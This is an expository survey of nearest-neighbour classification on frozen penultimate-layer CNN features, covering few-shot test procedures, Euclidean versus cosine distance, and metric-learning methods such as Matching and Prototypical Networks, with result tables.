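# Nearest-neighbour classification on the penultimate-layer features of trained convolutional networks

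## How the test works

Nearest-neighbour classification on penultimate-layer features tests what an image classifier has learned. A researcher takes a convolutional neural network trained to sort images into classes, removes the final layer, which produces the class, and uses the list of numbers from the layer before it as a description of each image. A new image then gets the label of the labelled image whose description is closest to its own.

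The method is most informative for classes that were missing from the network's training. If a network trained without a lynx class gives two photographs of lynxes similar features, it has learned more than how to recognise its original classes. How much more, and under what conditions, is disputed. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) used the method as a baseline and already described it as a common strategy in computer vision.

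### From pixels to features

A convolutional network passes an image, stored as a grid of pixel values, through a series of layers. In a convolutional layer, small windows of weights slide over the grid, and at each position the layer outputs a number that is large where the pixels match the pattern in the weights. Pooling layers shrink the resulting maps by merging neighbouring positions. Later layers work on the output of earlier ones, so their patterns can be more complex and cover more of the image. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, from the notes to Stanford's CS231n course, explains that the whole network is still a single function from raw pixels to class scores. The function is differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change in any weight would change the scores, and training depends on this calculation.

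The test uses the features a network computes just before its last layer. *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), an astronomy paper, describes the last steps of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network that it applies to telescope images. The final convolutional block produces 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 positions each. Average pooling replaces each map with its mean, which leaves 2,048 numbers. The last layer converts these into 1,000 scores, one for each class in ImageNet, the photograph collection on which researchers usually train such networks.

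The 2,048 numbers are the features, and together they form a vector x. The layer that holds them is the penultimate layer, the last one before the classification layer. The classification layer itself is simple:

scores = Wx + b

W is a table of weights with one row per class, and b holds one constant per class. To get the score for "cat", the network multiplies each feature by the matching weight in the cat row, sums the products and adds the cat constant. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer.

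Training adjusts W, b and all the earlier weights together to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, note that this loss directly pushes the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, meaning that flat boundaries can divide them. The loss has no term for the distance between two images. The test therefore uses x for a purpose that training did not address, and much of the disagreement about its results comes from this mismatch.

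Freezing a network means leaving its weights unchanged, so the same image always yields the same feature vector x. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, describes the usual method, which is to remove the final layers, keep the rest as a fixed feature extractor, and put any classifier on top. The length of x depends on the network's design. *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014), which did much to popularise the method, used 4,096 numbers per image.

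### The procedure

Most published versions of the test follow the same routine, which *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives as an algorithm. The steps below use a nearest-neighbour rule in place of the classifier.

1. Set aside some classes that the network never saw in training, and draw a few of them at random, usually five.
2. From each of these classes, draw one or a few images to serve as labelled examples, and some others to serve as test images.
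3. Run all the images through the frozen network and keep their feature vectors.
4. Measure the distance from each test image to the labelled examples.
5. Label each test image by the nearest-neighbour rule, and count the share of correct labels.
6. Repeat with fresh random draws, hundreds or thousands of times, and average the shares.

Papers describe the difficulty of such a task by its number of "ways", the classes to choose between, and "shots", the labelled examples per class. A 5-way 1-shot task has five new classes with one labelled image each. Chance accuracy is 1/N for N ways, or 20% for a 5-way task.

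Scores are comparable only at the same number of ways and shots. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, Vinyals and colleagues used the same network's classifier features to score 80.0% on 5-way 1-shot tasks and 69.5% on 20-way 1-shot tasks. The 20-way result is arguably more impressive, since chance is 5% there and 20% on 5-way tasks. Scores were lower on the photographs of miniImageNet, a set of 100 ImageNet classes introduced in the same paper. On its 5-way 1-shot tasks, nearest-neighbour matching reached 23.0% with raw pixels, barely above chance, and 36.6% with classifier features. Later work with deeper networks did much better. *SimpleShot* (Wang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) reported 64.3% with a 121-layer network after some simple processing of the features.

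Wang and colleagues averaged each 5-way score over 10,000 tasks with 15 test images per class, or 750,000 classifications. Averaging over so many gives a very narrow error margin, which is easy to misread. Because the randomly drawn tasks reuse the same images, the usual margin shows how much the score would vary with new tasks drawn from those images, not with different images. Lafargue and colleagues recomputed the margin without letting any image appear twice. On a test set of 840 texture photographs, it grew from about 0.5 percentage points to 4.5 for one method. On a set of 7.7 million drawings it shrank, because the 600 tasks had used only a small fraction of the data. Lafargue and colleagues recommend running competing methods on identical tasks and looking at the differences between their scores, since a task that is hard for one method tends to be hard for another. In one comparison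 on traffic signs, one method came out ahead under the usual margins and the other under this paired test. Small gaps between methods in the older literature are therefore somewhat doubtful.

### Rules for assigning the label

Step 5 can use different rules. The 1-NN rule gives a test image the label of the closest labelled example. The k-NN rule gives it the majority label among the k closest examples. The nearest-centroid rule averages the feature vectors of each class into one point, the centroid, and gives the image the label of the closest centroid.

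An example with a single feature shows how 1-NN, k-NN and nearest-centroid classification can differ. Class A has labelled examples at 0 and 6, class B has them at 7 and 9, and the test image is at 6.2. The closest example is the one at 6, so 1-NN predicts A. With k = 3, the neighbours are 6, 7 and 9, so the majority is B. The centroids are at 3 for A and 8 for B, so the nearest-centroid method also predicts B. The A example at 6 may be an unusual member of its class, and averaging reduces the influence of such examples.

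Laenen and Bertinetto (2020) point out in *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-Shot Learning* that the 1-NN and nearest-centroid rules are identical when each class has one labelled example. With more examples, they found the nearest-centroid rule the most accurate, though they tested networks trained with a distance-based loss rather than as ordinary classifiers. Wang and colleagues also use centroids when there is more than one example per class, so their five-shot "nearest-neighbour" scores are nearest-centroid scores. Tests with plenty of labelled data tend to use a vote among the nearest neighbours instead. For instance, *A Mutual Information Perspective on Combining Sample-Wise and Feature-Wise Contrastive Learning* (2026) classifies ImageNet images using features from a frozen ResNet-50, with a vote of the 200 nearest training images that gives closer neighbours more weight.

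Nearest centroid is closer to an ordinary classification layer than it looks. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) gives the short derivation. Write c for a class centroid and expand the squared distance with its sign reversed, so that larger means closer:

−‖x − c‖² = −x·x + 2c·x − c·c

The term x·x is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The remaining expression, 2c·x − c·c, is a row of weights times x plus a constant. The rule is therefore a linear classifier whose weights come from averaging a few examples, with no training.

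The usual alternative to these rules is the linear probe, a new classification layer trained on labelled examples while the network underneath stays frozen. Alain and Bengio introduced probes as a general tool. A probe learns how much weight to give each feature, whereas a nearest-neighbour rule uses the distances between feature vectors without learning any feature weights.

### Euclidean distance and cosine similarity

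The standard measure of closeness is Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between two points. For vectors x and y with D features each:

d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x_D − y_D)²)

The main competitor is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(x, y) = (x·y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x·y is the sum of the products of matching features, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, and does not depend on the vectors' lengths.

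Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can pick different nearest neighbours. Suppose a test image has features (1, 1), and two labelled examples, A and B, have features (6, 6) and (1, 0). B is nearer by Euclidean distance, at 1 compared with √50, or about 7.07, for A. A is nearer by cosine similarity, because it lies in the same direction as the test image and has a cosine of 1, while B lies 45 degrees away and has a cosine of about 0.71. Which example is the better match depends on whether the length of a feature vector carries information about the class, and this can't be determined from the geometry alone.

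The disagreement disappears once all vectors have length 1. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y

and if both lengths are 1, then x·y is the cosine and the right-hand side becomes 2 − 2cos(x, y). A larger cosine always means a smaller distance, so both measures rank the neighbours identically. Dividing each vector by its own length, a step known as L2 normalisation, therefore turns a Euclidean test into a cosine test. In the example, the test image and A both move to (0.71, 0.71), and their distance falls to zero. B is already of length 1 and stays put, at a distance of about 0.77.

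Many researchers also centre the features first, subtracting the average feature vector of the training images from every vector. This alone changes no Euclidean distance, since all the points shift together, but it does change angles. Suppose the average in the example were (3, 3). The test image would move to (−2, −2), A to (3, 3) and B to (−2, −3). A would now point the opposite way from the test image, with a cosine of −1, and B would be the nearest neighbour, with a cosine of 0.98. So "cosine similarity on the features" can mean two different tests, one with centring and one without. Cosine often scores better than raw Euclidean distance on classifier features, but a reported score means little without a description of how the features were processed.

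### Two numbers called "samples per class"

Papers on this subject use the phrase "samples per class" for two quantities that have almost nothing to do with each other.

The number of images per training class is how many pictures of each original class the network was trained on. It is 600 in miniImageNet, averages more than 1,200 across the 1,000 classes of the full ImageNet, and is only 20 in Omniglot, a set of drawn characters. The number of labelled examples per new class, or shots, is how many pictures of each unseen class the nearest-neighbour rule can use for comparison at test time, usually one or five. Wang and colleagues trained on 64 miniImageNet classes with 600 images each, then ran 5-way 1-shot tasks, in which the rule had one labelled image from each of five new classes.

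Changing the number of training images per class means training another network, with different features, whereas changing the number of shots leaves the network unchanged. The features stay the same when the shots go from one to five, so any rise in accuracy comes from a better estimate of where each new class lies. A statement such as "accuracy falls with fewer samples per class" is therefore nearly meaningless unless it specifies training images or shots. The same images can also serve both purposes. In the ImageNet test with 200 neighbours, the rule compares each test image with the images that trained the network.

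That last kind of test also differs in staying within the classes of the training data. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2016), in *How should we evaluate supervised hashing?*, showed how easy such a test can be. Hashing compresses images into short codes for fast search, and the accepted benchmark measured whether a search returned images of the same class as the query. Because all the classes were known in advance, the researchers could run a classifier and store its predicted class as the code. For ten classes this code takes four bits, and it scored 87.0 in mean average precision (a measure of how high the correct images rank in the results), against 62.1 for a purpose-built 48-bit method. It scored well because every image of a class ranks at the top whenever the classifier predicts that class correctly. A code that contains only the class name cannot separate two breeds of dog that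 the classifier was not trained on, yet it beat methods meant to preserve finer similarities.

To fix this, they trained on 75% of the classes and tested on the rest. A nearest-neighbour score on the training classes measures how well the network separates classes it was trained to separate. Testing on new classes shows whether distances between its features are still useful for telling classes apart. Vinyals and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier, trained without 118 randomly chosen classes, on 5-way 1-shot tasks. It reached 92.6% on classes it was trained on and 87.6% on the held-out ones. The five-point gap is smaller than one might expect, probably because the random selection left classes similar to most of the held-out ones in the training set.

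### Three views and four questions

The literature supports three views of what a score on new classes reveals. The first is that the features are general-purpose, because a network that has learned to tell many classes apart has learned to describe images in general. *CNN Features off-the-shelf* concluded from its results that such features "should be the primary candidate in most visual recognition tasks". The second is that the distance needs its own training. Vinyals and colleagues observe that nearest-neighbour methods can work without training but depend on the chosen metric, so they trained their network on the matching task itself. Methods that train the distance are called metric learning. The third is that the last hidden layer is fitted to its training classes. Alain and Bengio, summarising earlier work, describe the first layers of a network as fairly general and the last ones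 as "specific to the dataset being used". Many people hold more than one of these views about different networks.

Researchers disagree on four questions. The first is whether training on more images per class produces features that work better on new classes or features that only fit the training classes more tightly. The second is how far a poor score depends on the number of labelled examples per new class and the choice between Euclidean and cosine distance. The third is how much the similarity between the new classes and the training classes matters, since general-purpose features should transfer from dogs to aircraft better than features fitted to the training classes. The fourth is how much we can infer about the features from a nearest-neighbour score, because when the score is low, the features may lack the information that distinguishes the new classes, or they may contain it in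 a form that plain distance does not detect.

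## The case that classifier features are general-purpose

The idea that a trained classifier can describe images in general, and not only its training classes, goes back to AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Its designers, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, took five test photographs and found the six training photographs closest to each, using Euclidean distance between the 4,096-number vectors in the last hidden layer. The closest matches to an elephant photograph showed elephants, and the same held for dogs. The animals appeared in a variety of poses, and the matching photographs were generally not close in pixel values. The researchers took a small distance between two vectors as a sign that the upper layers treat the two images as similar. They gave no accuracy figure for these matches, and all five test photographs belonged to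 training classes.

### Linear classifiers on frozen features

In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) trained their own copy of AlexNet on ImageNet, froze it, and used the activations of its late layers as features for other datasets. On each new dataset they trained two standard linear classifiers, logistic regression and the support vector machine (SVM). With 30 labelled images per category, they reached 86.9% accuracy on Caltech-101, a collection of everyday object categories. The best earlier method, which combined five kinds of hand-designed feature, had reached 84.3%. On SUN-397, a set of 397 kinds of scene such as abbeys and diners, they got 40.9% against 38.0%, although the network had learned only to recognise objects. On 200 species of birds they got 58.8% against 56.8%.

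Donahue and colleagues' test on office objects gives the best idea of what the features leave out. They trained an SVM on Amazon product photographs and tested it on webcam pictures of the same kinds of object. It scored 11.1% with a standard hand-designed feature and 53.9% with AlexNet's last hidden layer. When the training images came from a digital SLR camera instead, the scores were 38.8% and 89.2%. The AlexNet features evidently varied much less with the camera than the hand-designed feature did. A version of the network with random weights did about as well as hand-designed features, so the gain came from the ImageNet training and not from the architecture alone.

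They also plotted accuracy on Caltech-101 against the number of labelled images per category. The SVM scored 33.0% with one image, where guessing would score about 1%, and reached the 86.9% above with thirty. These images are the labelled examples given to the SVM, so the curve is not evidence of how many images per class are needed to train a network.

Donahue and colleagues called the result a "generic visual feature". They also mapped the features with t-SNE, which lays out high-dimensional points on a page so that near neighbours stay near. Indoor and outdoor scenes formed separate groups, though no training label marked that difference, and they concluded that the features were "an excellent starting point for generalizing to unseen classes". The maps are the closest the paper comes to a test of distance, but they give only a visual impression, and they show the second-to-last hidden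 layer rather than the last.

A few months later, *CNN Features off-the-shelf* extended the evidence to tasks further and further from the network's training. The team, at KTH in Stockholm, trained SVMs on frozen features from OverFeat, a different ImageNet classifier. They scored 69.0% on 67 kinds of indoor scene, against 64.0% for the best method without a convolutional network. On 102 kinds of flower they scored 86.8% against 80.7%, and on birds 61.8% against 56.8%. They got these scores after adding cropped and rotated copies of the training images. Without the copies, indoor scenes fell to 58.4% and flowers to 74.7%, both below the older methods. The team also beat earlier systems on Pascal VOC, a set of 20 common object classes, but they point out that ImageNet more or less contains those classes already.

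Neither group got its best results from the penultimate layer. On Caltech-101 the last hidden layer was generally one or two points worse than the layer before it. The KTH team found that accuracy on Pascal VOC rose with depth until the last two fully connected layers, and used the first fully connected layer throughout. They had thought deeper layers would plausibly be more specific to the training task.

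### Where the early papers used distance

All of these accuracies come from trained linear classifiers. The KTH team used plain Euclidean distance only for image retrieval, which means finding other photographs of the same building or object, and the results there were more mixed. On 5,063 photographs of Oxford buildings, the distance between length-normalised features scored 32.2 in mean average precision, compared with 36.4 for an older method that counts small local patterns and 81.7 for the best specialised system.

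The team then compared patches of the photographs at several positions and sizes, which raised the Oxford score to 55.6. Further processing, including reducing the features to 500 dimensions and rescaling them to equal variance, raised it to 68.0. With both changes, the method narrowly beat the specialised systems on Paris landmarks (79.5 against 78.2) and on a set of holiday photographs (84.3 against 82.2). So the features contained most of the information needed for retrieval, but comparing them by raw distance used it poorly.

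Nearest-neighbour classification therefore tests a stronger claim than these papers did. A linear classifier can ignore a feature unrelated to class, but that feature still affects the distance between images. Suppose feature 1 is 0 for every image of class A and 1 for every image of class B, while feature 2 varies between 0 and 10 for reasons unrelated to class. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly using feature 1. But if a test image of class A is at (0, 9) and the labelled examples are at (0, 2) for A and (1, 8) for B, the distance to A is 7 and the distance to B is about 1.4, so the nearest-neighbour rule wrongly assigns the image to B. Good linear-classifier results show that the features contain class information, and good nearest-neighbour results would also show that this information accounts for much of the variation between images.

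### Why distance might work anyway

There is a mathematical reason to expect that it does, at least in part. The classification layer gives class c the score w_c·x + b_c, where w_c is that class's row of weights. The same expansion of the squared distance that links the nearest-centroid rule to a linear classifier turns this score into

score_c = −½‖x − w_c‖² + ½‖w_c‖² + b_c + ½‖x‖²

The last term is the same for every class, so it does not affect which class wins. If all the weight vectors have equal length and all the constants b_c are zero, the second and third terms don't affect it either. Only the distance then matters, so the class with the highest score is the one whose weight vector is closest to x. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the network predicts that class.

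Differences in the lengths of the weight vectors or in the constants can make the network pick a class other than the one whose weight vector is nearest to the features. For example, suppose the feature vector is x = (1, 1), the two classes have weights (1, 1) and (3, 0), and both constants are zero. The first weight vector equals x, but the scores are 2 and 3, so the network picks the second class because its weight vector is longer.

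When the conditions hold and the feature vectors also have a fixed length, then to reduce the classification loss the network has to move each image closer to its own class's weight vector relative to the others. Two images within a distance r of the same weight vector lie within 2r of each other, so a loss with no term for the distance between images can still pull images of one class together.

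This reasoning applies only to the training classes. A new class has no weight vector, and the derivation doesn't show that its images will have features close to one another. An ordinary classifier also doesn't meet the two conditions exactly.

### Weight imprinting

In 2018 Qi, Brown and Lowe, in *Low-Shot Learning with Imprinted Weights*, built a network that meets these conditions by scaling every feature vector and weight vector to length 1 and removing the constants. They also multiplied all scores by a learned number, because cosines range only from −1 to 1, which is too narrow for softmax. Without this multiplier, a cosine of 1 for the right class and −1 for all the others would give the right class a probability of only 6.9% when there are 100 classes.

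In such a network, features and class weights are the same kind of vector, so a feature vector can serve as a class's weights. To add a class without further training, Qi and colleagues run one labelled image through the network and copy its normalised feature vector into the classification layer as the new class's weights, which they call imprinting. With several images, they average the normalised vectors and rescale the average to length 1.

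One test used 200 species of birds. The network started with ImageNet weights and was then trained on 100 of the species, with about 30 images each. The other 100 were new. The network had to choose among all 200, so random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time.

| Labelled examples per new species | Imprinting only | Imprinting, then retraining the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.3% | 18.7% |
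| 2 | 28.7% | 30.2% |
| 5 | 39.5% | 46.1% |
| 10 | 45.8% | 59.4% |
| 20 | 49.3% | 68.8% |

*Accuracy on test images of the 100 new bird species.*

With one example per species, imprinting is equivalent to a nearest-neighbour classifier, so the 21.3% is direct evidence that distances between features remain useful for new classes. With more examples, using one averaged vector per species did better than storing every example and using the nearest. Qi and colleagues suspect that averaging cancels noise in the less consistent features. But in the retraining column, changing the features added almost 20 points with 20 examples per species, so the original features were far from ideal for the new birds.

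The evidence is also limited because all the new classes were birds, like the training classes, and ImageNet includes many birds. Qi and colleagues concede that the feature space may be "biased towards features that are salient and discriminative among base classes", meaning the training classes.

### Networks taken from a public library

Chowdhury, Jiang and colleagues (2021) ran a broader test in *Few-shot Image Classification*. By then many researchers were designing special training methods for tasks with few labelled examples. Chowdhury and colleagues tested how well published ImageNet classifiers could do without further training. They took five ResNets and four DenseNets, removed the classification layer from each, and froze the rest. They trained a small network with one hidden layer on top, using a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. They chose all the settings on bird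 images and did not change them afterwards.

Results on eight other datasets, each averaged over 600 random tasks, were compared with those of nine existing methods that also used ImageNet. One of these was the prototypical network, which trains its features for nearest-centroid classification.

| Dataset (5-way 5-shot) | Worst of the nine frozen networks | Best of the nine frozen networks | Prototypical network | Best existing method |
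|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 61.0% | 66.0% | 41.5% | 47.6% |
| FC100 (small photographs) | 71.9% | 80.0% | 64.7% | 75.7% |
| Omniglot | 94.0% | 96.7% | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Textures | 79.3% | 83.4% | 62.9% | 70.7% |
| Traffic signs | 78.8% | 85.3% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Fungi | 77.1% | 79.1% | 53.1% | 67.3% |
| Quick Draw (sketches) | 77.8% | 81.8% | 74.9% | 77.7% |
| Flowers | 95.3% | 96.8% | 86.7% | 92.1% |

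The best frozen network beat every existing method on seven of the eight datasets. On the eighth, Omniglot, the winning method had also trained on several other specialised datasets. The existing methods used an 18-layer ResNet, and the library's own 18-layer ResNet beat all of them on six datasets, so depth doesn't explain the result. FC100 shares a few classes with ImageNet, but aircraft models and fungi are very different from most of what ImageNet contains. This result is among the strongest evidence from that period for the general-purpose view.

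The classifier on top was a small trained network, so this is still not a nearest-neighbour result. A further experiment suggests that the training mattered. Chowdhury and colleagues joined the features of all nine networks into one vector of 13,984 numbers, which beat the best single network on every dataset in the 20-way and 40-way tasks with five shots. They then trained a linear classifier on the joined features for each dataset and listed the 20% of features with the largest weights. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of features in both divided by the number in either. The most similar pair of datasets scored below 0.5, and traffic signs averaged 0.108 against the others, no better than the score of about 0.11 expected from two random lists.

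So different tasks used different features. This fits a modest version of the general-purpose view, in which an ImageNet classifier computes many features, including those that most new tasks need. But nearest-neighbour classification with a plain distance cannot select the features a task needs.

No single network was the best general choice. The 152-layer ResNet came first on FC100 but last on Omniglot, traffic signs and sketches. Chowdhury and colleagues found no pattern that would let someone pick the right network in advance.

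### The claim in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now make the claim mostly for large self-supervised models, which train on images without labels. Most of these are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, rather than convolutional networks. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) present a 7-billion-parameter transformer and say that one such frozen model "can serve as a universal visual encoder". They trained small task-specific components on top of the frozen model and report state-of-the-art results in detecting objects, outlining them and estimating depth.

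Much like the KTH team in 2014, they use different methods for classification and retrieval. They identify species with linear probes, reaching 89.8% on iNaturalist 2021, a large collection of plant and animal photographs, against 87.0% for the best rival. They use plain cosine similarity only to find photographs of the same building, artwork or street.

Their results also show that linear probes and cosine similarity can rank models very differently. With linear probes, PEcore, a model trained on images paired with text, averages 94.5% across 12 smaller classification datasets, slightly above DINOv3's 93.0%. When the models rank photographs of Oxford landmarks by cosine similarity, PEcore scores 32.7 and DINOv3 scores 60.7. The tasks differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distance, but the linear-probe scores give no indication of the gap in landmark retrieval.

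Zhu, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder*, are more cautious, writing that a single existing model usually excels in only one or two kinds of task. They therefore combine several, training one large model to imitate three specialised ones and then training small models to imitate the large one. They compare the small models, with their weights frozen, on a range of tasks, including k-NN classification on ImageNet, where the main transformer version reaches 84.1% accuracy. They also trained convolutional versions but give no k-NN scores for them, because those networks lack the single summary vector used for the test.

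## The case that the distance must be trained

The classification loss depends on an image's features only through the class scores Wx + b, so a change in the features that leaves the scores the same also leaves the loss the same, however far it moves the image. Take again the two-feature example, in which only feature 1 (0 for class A, 1 for class B) depends on the class. Suppose the classification layer scores class A at 0 for every image, and class B at 20 times feature 1, minus 10. The class A image at (0, 9) then scores 0 for A and −10 for B, so the network gives A a probability of 0.99995 and the loss is about 0.00005. Training has almost nothing left to correct, yet the closest labelled example, at (1, 8), belongs to class B. Feature 2 has a weight of zero in both scores, so the gradient of the loss with respect to it is zero.

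The length of the feature vector causes a similar problem. If the constants b are zero, making a correctly classified image's vector ten times longer multiplies the gap between the correct class's score and each other class's score by ten, which lowers the loss. The vectors of two images from one class can point in the same direction with lengths of 5 and 50, and both images can have a tiny loss even though their vectors are 45 apart.

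Wu, Efros and Yu (2018), in *Improving Generalization via Scalable Neighborhood Component Analysis*, conclude that a classifier's features suit linear boundaries between the training classes but most likely don't suit new classes. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) notes that cross-entropy, still the standard loss, does not explicitly make classes compact or separate them widely. Training can still produce compact classes as a side effect, so the argument shows only that a meaningful distance isn't guaranteed. Experiments are needed to show how often networks end up with one anyway.

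### A learned distance for class averages

The idea is older than its use with deep networks. In 2013 Mensink, Verbeek and colleagues, in *Distance-Based Image Classification*, wanted to add new classes to a large image collection without retraining a classifier each time. They described images with Fisher vectors, a hand-designed description of 4,000 to 64,000 numbers, and used a nearest-centroid classifier with a distance that they trained:

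d(x, c) = ‖Tx − Tc‖²

Here c is a class centroid and T is a matrix, the same for every class, that shortens a vector. In the two-feature example, a T with the single row (1, 0) would delete the irrelevant feature. Mensink and colleagues learned T by turning the distances into class probabilities with a softmax over −½d and adjusting T to raise the probability of the correct class on the training images. Since T stays fixed afterwards, adding a class only requires averaging its images' vectors.

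On 1,000 ImageNet classes, this did about as well as linear SVMs and, unexpectedly, better than the more flexible k-NN rule. The T learned on those 1,000 classes also gave competitive results on a set of 10,000 classes. Later methods apply the same principle to a whole convolutional network, so training changes the features themselves.

### Matching Networks

Vinyals and colleagues trained their Matching Network on small tasks like those it would be tested on, on the principle that "test and train conditions must match".

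1. Draw a few training classes, for instance five, with one or a few labelled examples of each. Draw some more images of the same classes as queries.
2. Run all the images through the network to get their features.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between a query x and each labelled example xᵢ.
4. Turn the similarities into weights that sum to one, which the paper calls attention: aᵢ = exp(cos(x, xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(cos(x, xⱼ)).
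5. Add up the weights of each class's examples to get the probability of that class.
6. Take the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability as the loss, and adjust the network to reduce it.

Researchers call each such task an episode. The next episode uses different classes, so the network can't reduce the loss by learning a fixed list of them. It has to place images of the same class close together, whichever classes come up. At test time, the network labels images of new classes by following the same steps except the last.

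Vinyals and colleagues compared this with cosine matching on the frozen features of an ordinary classifier.

| Task | Frozen classifier features | Matching Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 5-way 1-shot | 80.0% | 98.1% |
| Omniglot, 5-way 5-shot | 95.0% | 98.9% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | 69.5% | 93.8% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | 89.1% | 98.5% |
| miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | 36.6% | 41.2% |
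| miniImageNet, 5-way 5-shot | 46.0% | 56.2% |

Training that imitates the test probably accounts for only part of the large gap on Omniglot. A Siamese network, which learns to judge whether two drawings show the same character, reached 88.0% on the 20-way 1-shot task, so training on pairwise comparisons recovered about 18 of the 24 points. The advantage of training on comparisons was also smaller on different images. When the networks trained on Omniglot classified ten handwritten digits from one example of each, the classifier features scored about 63%, the Siamese network 70% and the Matching Network 72%.

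On miniImageNet the one-shot gain was under five points. A more elaborate version, in which the features of each image also depend on the other labelled examples in the task, raised the score from 41.2% to 44.2%.

### Prototypical Networks

In *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, Jake Snell, Kevin Swersky and Richard Zemel kept the episodes but replaced the individual labelled examples with class centroids, and cosine similarity with squared Euclidean distance. If c_k is the centroid of class k's labelled examples, the probability of class k for a query x is

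p(k) = exp(−‖x − c_k‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − cⱼ‖²)

and the loss, for correct class y, is

‖x − c_y‖² + log Σⱼ exp(−‖x − cⱼ‖²)

The distance is now part of the loss. In the two-feature example, the query at (0, 9) has a squared distance of 49 to the class A example at (0, 2) and 2 to the class B example at (1, 8), so its distance loss is about 47. The classification loss for the same features was 0.00005. Training with the distance loss would shrink feature 2 quickly.

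Snell and colleagues scored 96.0% on 20-way 1-shot Omniglot tasks, compared with 93.8% for Matching Networks. On miniImageNet, with a newer split of training and test classes, they scored 49.4% with one example per class and 68.2% with five, while Matching Networks scored 43.4% and 51.1%. Centroids can't explain the one-shot gain, because the centroid of one example is the example itself. In that case the two methods differ only in the distance and the design of the training tasks. Snell and colleagues found that Euclidean distance beat cosine, and that 20-way training tasks worked better than 5-way ones even for a 5-way test. They suspect that harder tasks force the network to make finer distinctions.

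The average of a class's points has the smallest total squared Euclidean distance to them, which makes it a natural summary of the class. The average does not generally minimize total cosine distance. But this argument for squared Euclidean distance concerns networks trained with that distance from the start, and cosine distance can perform better on the features of an ordinary classifier.

### Neighbourhood component analysis

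Neighbourhood component analysis (NCA) dispenses with both episodes and centroids. Wu and colleagues scaled it up to the whole of ImageNet. For each training image i, they compute the probability of picking every other training image j as its neighbour:

p_ij = exp(cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)/σ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(cos(xᵢ, x_k)/σ)

The loss for image i is the negative logarithm of the total probability of picking a neighbour from its own class. The constant σ, set to 0.05, controls how sharply the probabilities favour the closest images.

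The ordinary classification loss pulls every image of a class towards a single weight vector. Under NCA, an image needs only some close neighbours from its own class, and the rest of the class may be far away. A class can therefore form several clusters, such as birds in flight and birds on a branch.

The obstacle to training the distance is computation, since every training step would need up-to-date features for the whole dataset. Wu and colleagues instead stored a 128-number vector for each image and refreshed it only when that image came up in training. For a million images, the vectors take up about half a gigabyte, and training takes about 30% longer.

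When a 50-layer ResNet was tested on the ImageNet classes it was trained on, a vote of 30 neighbours was right 76.7% of the time with NCA features and 75.1% with ordinary classifier features. The ordinary network's classification layer got 76.0%. Cosine distance on features that weren't trained for it came within one point of the classifier, which counts against the strongest form of the argument from the loss.

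Wu and colleagues found a wider gap when they trained on broad labels and tested on narrow ones. They trained one network with NCA and one the ordinary way on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and both scored about 81.5% on those categories. When the nearest-neighbour vote used the dataset's 100 narrower classes as labels, the NCA features scored 62.3% and the ordinary features 54.2%. A linear classifier trained on the ordinary features reached 58.7%, so the distance caused part of the shortfall, and some of the detail was probably missing from the features or hard to extract. Both networks had seen images of the narrower classes in training, but without the narrower labels.

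On classes with no images in training, how NCA compared with the episode-based methods depended on the size of the network. With a small network on miniImageNet, NCA was roughly on par, scoring 50.3% with one example per class and 64.1% with five, compared with 49.4% and 68.2% for Prototypical Networks. With an 18-layer ResNet, it scored 57.8% and 72.8%, slightly ahead of the best earlier results for networks of similar size, which were 57.0% and 71.1%. Those came from Relation Networks, which learn the comparison function along with the features.

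### The reply from ordinary classifiers

Several teams then found that the ordinary classifiers in these comparisons had been weak. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) reran the main methods under common conditions, using networks of different depths. They trained an ordinary classifier on all the training classes at once, froze it, and trained a new classification layer on the few labelled examples. Adding random crops, flips and colour changes to the classifier's training images raised its 5-shot miniImageNet score from 54.5% to 62.5%, about one percentage point below Matching Networks.

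| 5-way task | Network | Ordinary classifier | Matching Networks | Prototypical Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, 1-shot | 4 layers | 42.1% | 48.1% | 44.4% |
| miniImageNet, 1-shot | 18 layers | 51.8% | 52.9% | 54.2% |
| miniImageNet, 5-shot | 4 layers | 62.5% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| miniImageNet, 5-shot | 18 layers | 74.3% | 68.9% | 73.7% |
| Birds, 1-shot | 4 layers | 47.1% | 60.5% | 50.5% |
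| Birds, 1-shot | 18 layers | 65.5% | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Birds, 5-shot | 4 layers | 64.2% | 75.3% | 76.4% |
| Birds, 5-shot | 18 layers | 82.9% | 84.5% | 86.6% |

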